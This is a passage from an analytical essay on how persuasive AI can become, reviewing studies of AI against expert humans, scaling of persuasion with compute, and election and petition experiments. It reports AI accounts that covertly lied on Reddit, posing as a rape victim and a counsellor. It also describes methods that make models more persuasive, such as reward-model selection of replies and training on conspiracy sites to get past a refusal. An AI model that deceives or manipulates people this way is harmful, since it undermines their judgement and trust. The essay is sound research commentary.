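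Ten words can also be more powerful than they look. Many parents would run into the flames if they were told "Your house is on fire and your daughter is inside" and believed it. The sentence works by giving them a reason to act, but only if they believe it. A persuader who is lying still has to be believed, and no choice of words guarantees that. This suggests a narrower version of Caplan's point, which seems to me right about very short messages but doesn't cover a persuader who has had time to earn trust.

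A related argument is that an AI that can only send text is like a chess engine playing with half its pieces, and with few enough pieces even a brilliant player loses to a mediocre one. Results from handicap games partly support this. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, the amateur rated about 1100 won roughly 2% of games against Stockfish when it started without a rook, half when it lacked both bishops, and 90% when it lacked its queen. But removing the queen helps the human much less when the engine is designed to play without one. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that in fast games a person needs to be close to international master level just to break even against its version without a queen.

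*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends playing these engines to people who assume that structural advantages beat intelligence. For persuasion, this suggests only that where today's chatbots struggle with some limit of text, an AI trained to work within that limit might struggle less. But an engine with too few pieces still loses, and text leaves out a large part of human persuasion, such as a salesperson offering a test drive or a mother looking hurt.

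In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish tasks by what limits human performance. In chess the limit is computation, so a machine that calculates faster and better can far outperform any person. In writing the limits are intrinsic to the task, and in medical research they come from missing knowledge. They argue that most tasks aren't like chess, and predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest.

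*AI is not normal technology* replies that people said similar things about chess. In 1968 the international master David Levy wagered that he would still be ahead of every chess program a decade later, and he was right. Levy also predicted, in 1996, that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to zero. Kasparov won by four points to two, then lost the rematch in 1997. The essay considers the prediction about persuasion already close to failing, and cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually won debates against humans. That study is evidence about persuasion in general, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about getting people to act against their own interest, which is a different task and harder to test. Even if they are wrong, an AI that is somewhat better at this task than a skilled swindler may still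 fail with most people.

How much a lead in skill matters depends on the activity. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* measures the lead of chess engines by the head start that would make a top human competitive. That head start was about one pawn when computers first beat the world champion and is about 2.4 pawns now. The essay rounds this up to three, roughly three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster, and estimates how much an equally large lead would help an AI predict world events. By this admittedly rough calculation, when a prediction market gives a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen, the AI would give it 62% on average. A lead that wins practically every game of chess adds 12 percentage points here because much of what happens in the world is hard for anyone to foresee.

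Persuasion probably has some of this unpredictability. Whether somebody buys a car today may depend on a conversation with their sister that the salesperson never hears about. That makes a plateau, or at least a slow climb, more likely, although a persuader who talks to the same person every day for a year can wait for a better moment.

Evolution provides another argument for a low ceiling. Humans have always depended on winning allies and partners, so natural selection has presumably long been improving our ability to persuade. There was no comparable selection for skill at algebra. *Persuasion as a Major Transition in Evolution* treats persuasion as the use of signals to alter another's behaviour, and connects the evolution of the brain with social life. If people already persuade almost as well as possible, a machine has little room to do better.

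AI did better than elite debaters, so evolution hadn't brought humans to the limit of persuasion in text conversations. But when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over coached debaters disappeared. Humans may therefore be near the limit of what a given number of words can do, and the AI's advantage may come from producing more of them. Selection also worked on listeners, whose defences developed against other humans. A long, careful letter used to show that its writer had taken trouble over it. An AI can write a thousand such letters quickly, and people may take a while to stop being impressed by them.

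The case for a high ceiling often begins with a comparison to children. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an intelligent adult can convince a child to do things that aren't in the child's interest, by knowing more, reasoning better and manipulating more skilfully. A superhuman AI might have the same advantage over adults. The comparison makes a large advantage easy to imagine, but it leaves out that children depend on adults for nearly everything and have little experience of being cheated. Even with these advantages, adults sometimes fail to persuade young children.

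Another argument doesn't assume that AI would have any persuasive skills that humans lack. Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders are extraordinarily persuasive, but each works only on certain people. An AI that could do what every one of them does, and choose the right approach for each listener, would be more persuasive than any of them. Suppose there are ten such persuaders and each can win over 15% of the population. If susceptibility to each persuader is independent of susceptibility to the others, then 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80% of people, are susceptible to at least one of them.

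The result depends heavily on that assumption. If all ten persuaders succeed with the same credulous 15%, combining their methods gains nothing. The AI also has to work out which approach suits each person, preferably without trying the others first. And it may not be able to copy what made the persuaders effective. Rasputin's influence over the Russian imperial couple, for example, owed much to their belief that he could heal their son, who had haemophilia.

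## AI against the best human persuaders

Until 2026, most direct comparisons suggested that language models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. On average, AI was ahead by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If people's answers on an agreement scale typically varied by 25 points (one standard deviation), that lead would be half a point.

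The 12 comparisons tested quite different things, and their results varied by more than chance would explain. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven had participants read a single written message instead of having a conversation. After adjusting for model, topic and format together, Hölbling and colleagues found that AI did about half a standard deviation better against humans in conversations than in single messages. That figure is shaky, because the same analysis ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, and 12 data points are very few for so many adjustments. Even so, an average over GPT-3's vaccination leaflets and Claude's political conversations doesn't describe either well.

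Linch describes two other tests, based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In OpenAI's test, contractors rated arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the forum and placed them at about the 78th percentile of human users. Researchers in Zurich ran GPT-4o on the forum itself without telling anyone, and its accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile for changing minds. The accounts also lied, for example by posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Linch finds the covert test more realistic because people who use AI to manipulate others will lie too. But the lying also makes the comparison with humans less clean, because honest users can't match invented credentials.

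### A quiz with money on both sides

In many such comparisons, the human persuaders have little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid the human persuaders for success. In their main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and earned money for correct ones. Some worked alone. The rest chatted during the quiz with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, who earned money by getting the quiz taker to choose a particular answer. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

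| Correct answers | Alone | With a human | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader argues for the right answer | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Persuader argues for the wrong answer | 70% | 62% | 55% |

Claude was better than the paid humans at arguing for both right and wrong answers. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was significantly better than the humans only at arguing for wrong answers.

The quiz is a small version of the 2 + 2 = 5 test, because quiz takers had good reason to reject the persuader's answer whenever it was wrong. People working alone got about 30 of every 100 answers wrong. On balance, Claude's honest arguments corrected 12 of those 30, or about 41%, while its dishonest arguments turned 15 of the 70 right answers into wrong ones, or about 22%. Claude was therefore clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but it could still do harm by talking people out of about one right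 answer in five.

Quiz takers also became more resistant as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further one. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it. Liu and colleagues found that these people went along with Claude 73% of the time before that experience and 61% afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

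### The contest with experts

Paid strangers and Reddit users aren't the best human persuaders, so none of these comparisons could show that AI is more persuasive than the best humans. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first posted in June 2026 and revised that November, came much closer by comparing AI with expert humans. It reports four preregistered experiments, for which the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners.

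The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or abolish the two-child benefit cap. The conversations were typed, lasted about 14 minutes, and had at most ten turns. Listeners could leave after the second turn, and the researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers instructed all six to argue with plenty of information, the strategy that had worked best in a 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

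The researchers selected the human persuaders carefully. To find gifted amateurs, they held a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, and the other groups used the same ones.

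| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues seven days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
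| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging £8 to £10, based on how well they did relative to AI. Lack of motivation is therefore a poor explanation for AI's lead.

A few people could have been more persuasive than AI even though the average person was not. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater, compared with an AI average of 13.9 pp in those experiments. The method can understate the effects of exceptional people because it pulls noisy individual results towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates (the coached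 debaters have two each) were significantly above AI. If every human had been as good as AI, about 16 estimates would have been significantly above it by chance.

These are the best human persuaders anyone has tested against AI in text. They don't include anyone like Bill Clinton, Linch's example of peak human ability, whose persuasiveness depends on being there in person.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

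In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap by giving 43 returning debaters a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. Debaters could argue with the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point in an old transcript. After two four-hour sessions, their messages were 19% longer and contained more facts. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which could be chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

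Shortening and slowing the AI's replies worked better. Debaters in the first experiment wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write about 51 words and take about 92 seconds per reply, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This complicates the claim that AI is better "under the same conditions", because the claim depends on whether writing speed is a condition or an ability. A charity choosing between a canvasser and a chatbot has no reason to slow the chatbot down, which suggests treating speed as an ability. But the platform caused some of the difference. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner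 had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can paste in prepared answers.

Speech might shift the balance further. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking, whereas people commonly speak at around 150. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud, and few listeners would sit through several. The researchers tested only text and say that humans might do better, or worse, by voice or face to face. They also cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which attentive listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

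### Facts, and whether they have to be true

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's advantage comes mainly from claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. An automated system extracted the claims from each conversation and checked them against the web. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so an increase from 5 claims to 10 is associated with about the same gain as an increase from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between full-speed AI and humans.

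Listeners' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much listeners felt they had learned by about 12 points out of 100 each. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only about half as much, and listeners found the slower AI more human.

A rough calculation partly supports the account. The slowed AI made a third as many claims as the fast one and lost 4.2 pp, so each doubling of claims corresponded to about 2.6 pp. At that rate, the 54% increase in claims from coaching should have gained the debaters about 1.6 pp. They gained 1.0 pp, which is close enough given the uncertainty. But the increase was only 1.6 claims, so the coached debaters made four or five per conversation. The slowed AI made 12 and should have beaten them by more than 3 pp, but it only tied. The debaters must have gained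 more per claim, perhaps by choosing better ones or by doing something that a count of claims misses. The experiment also changed the AI's speed, length and number of claims all at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

Inaccurate claims seem to have persuaded listeners about as well as accurate ones. Listeners were also very bad at telling the two apart. The correlation between the accuracy of the claims and listeners' impression of it was 0.05. Some models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate.

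This weakens a reassuring interpretation of the contest. The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), argues that persuasion by facts is good news for human reasonableness. If an AI needs evidence to persuade, it can only persuade people of what it can reasonably claim about reality. These results suggest that the limit is looser, and depends on what sounds reasonable to a listener who has fifteen minutes and isn't checking the claims. There is still a limit, because persuaders made the inaccurate claims while trying to be believed, and absurd ones might have failed.

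In the quiz, by contrast, whether a claim was true made a clear difference, possibly because quiz takers often half knew the answer already. Most people don't know how much the two-child benefit cap saves the Treasury, so an invented figure looks much like a real one to them.

### Giving away part of £1

The fourth experiment measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from the fundraising firm Appco UK competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had collected £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. After a conversation of about ten minutes, listeners could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

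In the revised analysis, people who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus (about 15 pence) than people who had talked to a canvasser. In the June version, the difference was 10.8 points, and AI increased both the number of people who gave anything and the amount that donors gave.

Clark's *Import AI 462* repeats the June summary's claim that AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio compares an AI effect of 17.2 pp with a canvasser effect of 6.4 pp, and it is unreliable because the confidence interval for the canvassers ran from 0 to 12.8 pp. The true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3, if the canvassers' effect was at the top of that range, to enormous, if it was near zero. The difference in pence is a more reliable measure.

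The firm's earlier donors had given about £36.50 each on average. Giving away part of a bonus received minutes earlier is a much smaller decision, and both Linch and the researchers warn that the result may not carry over to larger ones. The canvassers were also typing to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders the listener already knows and trusts, and much successful fundraising comes from such people, for example a colleague running a marathon.

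### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the listeners to a follow-up survey, which they hadn't preregistered. AI's effect on opinions in the first two experiments had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points a median of ten months after the conversations. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Because so little of AI's effect remained, any lasting lead over the debaters is probably small. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

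These results come from isolated conversations, but many people talk to an AI every day. Repetition might sustain or strengthen an effect, which Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing. It might also weaken the effect, as it did in the quiz when the AI kept arguing for wrong answers.

### How much the listener still mattered

The contest shows that AI was more persuasive than its human opponents in typed conversations with strangers who had agreed to take part. Whether this carries over to ordinary life is a separate question, and Tadepalli denies that it does. In March 2026 the lead researcher gave a talk at Cambridge titled *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion? The Science of Superhuman Persuasion*. "Superhuman" is a fair word for these results if it means more persuasive than the human competitors. The results don't show that AI overrides people's deliberative control, and some of them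 are evidence against it.

About half of the listeners who initially opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to AI. Some of the 48% who did had presumably moved only slightly to cross the midpoint of the scale, or would have crossed it after a neutral conversation.

Knowledge still made a difference. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 pp among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 pp among those who knew more. These figures compare AI with humans, so they don't directly measure how well knowledge protects people against AI. But the better-informed listeners must have moved less than the others when they talked to AI, unless knowing more makes people easier for humans to persuade, which seems unlikely.

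Initial disagreement didn't narrow AI's lead in the same way. The lead was 8.7 pp among listeners who were relatively opposed to the policy at the start and 3.7 pp among those who were relatively favourable. This may be partly because someone who already rates a policy at 85 can't go up by much. Still, the results don't support the idea that people are safe from AI persuasion on subjects where they disagree with it.

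The contest was a poor test of override, which it wasn't designed to measure. The researchers didn't train listeners to resist or ask them to try. None of the ten policies was plainly wrong, so the contest included nothing like the 2 + 2 = 5 test. The listeners were also volunteers, paid about £12 an hour, so the data exclude people who wouldn't spend 14 minutes with a persuader.

The quiz came closer to testing override, because participants lost money when they believed a false argument. Most of the false arguments failed, but the quiz used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Repeating it with a current model would reveal more about override than another debate about the monarchy.

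## How persuasive effect grows with model size, training and information

The contest with experts tested a handful of leading models at one point in time. Evidence for a threshold could also come from comparing weaker models with stronger ones, where a sudden jump in persuasive effect would be the clearest sign of a change in kind. Researchers have made this comparison twice on a large scale, first with single messages and then with conversations.

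### Single messages from 24 models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (published in PNAS in 2025), used 24 language models to write arguments of about 200 words on ten American policy issues, such as assisted suicide and border restrictions. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers assumed had 300 billion parameters each because the developers hadn't published the sizes. The 25,982 participants read one message or none, then rated how much they agreed with the policy.

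The effect rose by about 0.9 percentage points each time the number of parameters doubled. The same gain therefore requires adding one billion parameters to a 1-billion-parameter model, but a hundred billion to a 100-billion-parameter model. A model with 7 billion parameters was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus. The researchers also tried curves that could bend upwards or downwards, and found no evidence that these fit the data better.

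The researchers estimated a ceiling of about 12 percentage points for single messages from models like these. The case for a ceiling rests on their explanation of why size helped, because a logarithmic curve keeps rising by the same amount with every doubling. They gave each message one point each for readable English, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. Models that averaged 2 points or less persuaded nobody, and the effect climbed steeply between 2.5 and 3 points. After the researchers adjusted for this "task completion" score, size made no significant difference. The leading models already had the maximum score of 3, so they could not improve on it.

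That steep climb, which resembles a threshold, comes at the bottom of the scale, where models become able to produce a coherent argument at all. If larger models also argued better in ways the task completion score misses, size should still have predicted the persuasive effect after adjusting for that score, but it did not. The researchers caution against relying heavily on this result because they had not planned the analysis in advance and could not randomly assign task completion. They also had not trained any of the models to persuade, so models with that training could have a higher ceiling.

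### Conversations with larger models

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 British political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. The study's figure of 76,977 participants counts people each time they took part, and 42,357 different people did so. They varied the model, its training, its instructions and its access to personal information, which let them estimate the effect of each separately.

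| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a single message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 |
| Later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, companies' own models | 0.6 |
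| Personalisation | 0.4 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 (could be chance) |

For comparison, the average effects without these changes were mostly between 7 and 11 pp.

Not every study finds a clear advantage for conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A gain of three or four points is hard to detect in a smaller experiment, which may fully explain the disagreement.

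The researchers measured the effect of size using 17 models with no special training in persuasion. Each tenfold increase in training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, was associated with a gain of 1.6 percentage points in persuasive effect (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). A flexible curve predicted the results of models left out of the fit no better than a straight line did. The test would have detected a large jump, but with 17 models it could have missed a small kink.

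If the trend continued, a model with a hundred times the compute of the leading models of early 2025 would move opinions by about 14 percentage points instead of 10.6. A gain of ten points from size alone would take about two million times the compute. Despite these diminishing returns, a developer that multiplied its compute by the same factor every year would get the same gain in persuasion every year.

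The line is much less informative about the models people use. Among models that companies had trained with their own undisclosed methods, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of only 0.3 pp (interval −1.2 to 1.9). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 pp, more than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which probably took about five and twelve times as much compute to train. It also moved opinions more than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was presumably the same size. The difference between the two versions came from changes in OpenAI's training and was larger than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

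### Training a model to persuade

The most successful training method in the experiments uses a second model, called a reward model, to choose the persuading model's replies, and leaves the persuading model itself unchanged. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuaded the person would be. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model drafts at least 12 replies, and the person sees only the one that the reward model scores highest.

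For example, someone might oppose a sugar tax because it hits poor families hardest. One draft reply might dispute that claim, another might give figures on tooth decay in poor areas, and a third might agree and suggest spending the revenue on school meals. The reward model only predicts which draft will work best, based on what the person has said.

Choosing the best draft helps more when the drafts differ more, and gains almost nothing when they are nearly identical. Adding more drafts has diminishing returns too. If their predicted effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2. The researchers suspect that the method did less for companies' own models because those models' replies may be more uniform. They also chose only among drafts that followed the same persuasive strategy, and think that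 choosing across strategies would probably work better.

With this method, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that can run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, although it took roughly a fiftieth of the compute to train. Limiting access to the largest models would therefore do little to stop someone from using the method.

Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, by contrast, made them hardly more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found almost the reverse. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters in three stages. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, because it had otherwise refused to write persuasive texts, and then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. In the last stage, it learned from pairs of arguments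 for the same claim, one of which had persuaded people more than the other. In the experiment, 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny or enlarge the Supreme Court. Imitation increased the average change of opinion by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage. The last stage added 0.03, which could easily be chance.

The two results may conflict less than they seem. The models in the British experiments could already argue competently before they imitated anything. A model just trained on conspiracy websites may have been bad at writing ordinary arguments, so imitation may have mainly taught it to do the task, as greater size seems to have done for the models in 2024. The last stage also reused the previous stage's data, so there may have been little left to learn.

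I wouldn't put much weight on the experiment either way. The researchers hadn't preregistered it, and their GPT-4 texts did no better than neutral ones, which differs from the results of most other work. In a supplementary analysis, the GPT-4 texts did better than the neutral ones at low, medium and high levels of initial agreement, which is hard to reconcile with their nearly identical averages.

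### Facts, personal details and accuracy

Of the eight sets of instructions in the British experiments, the one that told models to use facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views, both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 percentage points, although the contest with experts suggests that the gain per claim shrinks as the number of claims grows.

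Personal information increased persuasion much less than many people had feared. The models received up to eleven pieces of information about each person, including age, party, initial opinion and the reasons for it, but no method of personalization added more than 1 percentage point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had found no significant difference between tailored and untailored messages from GPT-4. That result is compatible with an effect of 0.4 percentage points, which would take a very large experiment to detect.

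This counts against one argument for a high ceiling, that an AI could choose the right approach for each listener in a way no single salesperson can. Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments, and on these issues they seem to have responded to much the same ones. However, an assistant could learn far more about someone from a year of daily conversations than from eleven answers on a form.

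Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of two professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the model was instructed to use facts and 78% otherwise. That version's share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower than that of its less persuasive predecessor. The reward model made open models more persuasive but slightly less accurate, while imitation improved their accuracy without making them more persuasive.

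The experiments suggest that false claims are not what persuades people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, its claims became less accurate and it was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Conditions with more false claims also didn't produce larger effects once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model that has to come up with 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

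These ways of increasing persuasion can also be combined. The researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on the AI's training, instructions and access to personal information. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 overall. Among people who had initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points. The AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

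### Voters in three countries

The British experiments asked people about issues, whereas in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for candidates in national elections in the US, Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

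Support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that shift remained a month later. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points. For comparison, political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

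Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The figures below compare people who talked to a chatbot supporting a candidate with people who talked to one supporting that candidate's rival.

| Candidate | Increase in people choosing the candidate (pp) |
|---|---|
| Harris (US) | 3.1 |
| Trump (US) | 2.2 |
| Carney (Canada) | 8.4 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 |
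| Trzaskowski (Poland) | 9.5 |
| Nawrocki (Poland) | 6.3 |

Because the two chatbots moved people in opposite directions, each one's effect was smaller than the gap between them. In the US, the share of people choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with the pro-Trump one.

Facts mattered here as well, though not consistently. When the Canadian chatbot was told to avoid facts and evidence, the effect for Poilievre fell from 9.8 to about 3 percentage points, but the effect for Carney did not fall significantly.

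The difference in AI's persuasive effect between a presidential candidate and a ballot measure on psychedelics is larger than the gain that the British experiments predict from a hundredfold increase in compute. A persuasion curve therefore applies only to the kind of question it was measured on. An AI that had reached some threshold on drug policy could still be far below it on whether to vote for Trump.

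### Opinions and signatures

Each curve also describes the effect on one particular outcome, and in nearly all of them so far that outcome is opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues ran petition experiments with 14,779 British participants and found almost no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing. People who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. Signing required them to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

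The second experiment compared eight strategies. The best had more than ten times the effect of the worst on opinions, and some had no significant effect on them. All eight increased signing, however. Supplying facts about the issue raised it by 16.2 points, getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

In the first experiment, how much people said they had learned likewise correlated strongly with changes in support for the petition (0.87) but not with signing it (−0.15). Giving more facts per conversation may therefore make a future AI better at changing minds without making it much better at getting signatures. The researchers suspect that the main obstacle to getting people to act is getting them to talk to the AI at all.

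Signing a petition is also a small step for someone who already agrees with it. We can infer little from these results about actions that people have strong reasons to avoid, where override would matter most.

### How a score can produce a jump

Even for a single question and a single outcome, the shape of the curve depends on how researchers score the answers. In an invented example, five models each move every listener 3 points further than the one before, so the average effect rises in equal steps from 3 to 15 points. The number of supporters, meaning listeners who end up above 50, may rise in unequal steps.

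The table shows this for two groups of ten listeners, none of whom start above 50. In the first group, most people are mildly opposed, with initial ratings of 35, 38, 39, 40, 40, 41, 41, 42, 43 and 46. In the second, initial ratings are evenly spaced, at 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50.

| Model | Average effect (pp) | Supporters, mildly opposed group | Supporters, evenly spread group |
|---|---|---|---|
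| A | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| E | 15 | 9 | 3 |

In the mildly opposed group, model D wins over eight people out of ten, while model C wins over three. D moved each person only 3 points further than C did, the same improvement that C made on B. The count jumps because five of the people started between 39 and 41, so they needed about the same shift to cross the midpoint. In the evenly spread group, the same five models produce no jump.

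Counting supporters can also hide a real jump. If a sixth model moved someone from 5 to 45, that would be a large change in opinion, but the number of supporters would stay the same.

Reporting how many people changed their views can also make small effects sound large. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which nearly 20% of Trump supporters reduced their support after talking to an AI. Someone whose support fell from 90 to 89 would count the same as someone whose support fell from 90 to 20.

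It is sometimes right to count how many people are on each side. If the ten mildly opposed listeners were a town council, the difference between C and D would decide the vote, and a regulator worried about elections might reasonably set a threshold there. But that threshold would mark a change in the council's decision, and nothing new would have happened to any councillor's judgement.

### Beyond the measured range

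The effect grows steadily with model size, and faster with some kinds of training and instruction, but none of these curves jumps at the top. In the contest with experts, newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 moved opinions by about 13 percentage points, which is higher than most of the 2025 results, though not dramatically higher. This comparison is rough because the issues and the length of the conversations also differed.

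A steady rise over this range could be the early part of a curve that later saturates smoothly, levels off or jumps. The straight line describes only the models it was fitted to, so it can't show which will happen. None of those models was trained on months of contact with the same people, which is when a persuader could learn most about a listener.

The experiments lasted minutes, and the effect of repeated conversations is largely guesswork. Suppose that each conversation moves someone by 10 points and that 40% of the accumulated effect remains a month later, roughly as in the British follow-up. With one conversation a month, the total effect would approach about 17 points just after each conversation and fall back to about 7 before the next. If part of the effect never faded, the total would keep growing. If the listener got tired of the arguments, or began to distrust the AI as the quiz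 takers did, the total could shrink towards zero.

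## How far a careful reasoner can be moved

Persuasion has a mathematical limit for one kind of idealised listener, who starts with a probability that a claim is true and revises it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much evidence should change a belief. The limit holds however many conversations she has and however skilled the persuader is.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the limit with a prosecutor who always wants a conviction. He and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report whatever he finds. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, and why.

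If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone. If he always uncovers the whole truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He does best with a test that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Test points to guilt | Test points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

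Half of the people in the first column are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them. She convicts 60 people even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent. Her reasoning is sound, and she gets 70 verdicts right, exactly as many as if she had acquitted everyone. The prosecutor has replaced 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions, and the example assumes that the judge minds both equally.

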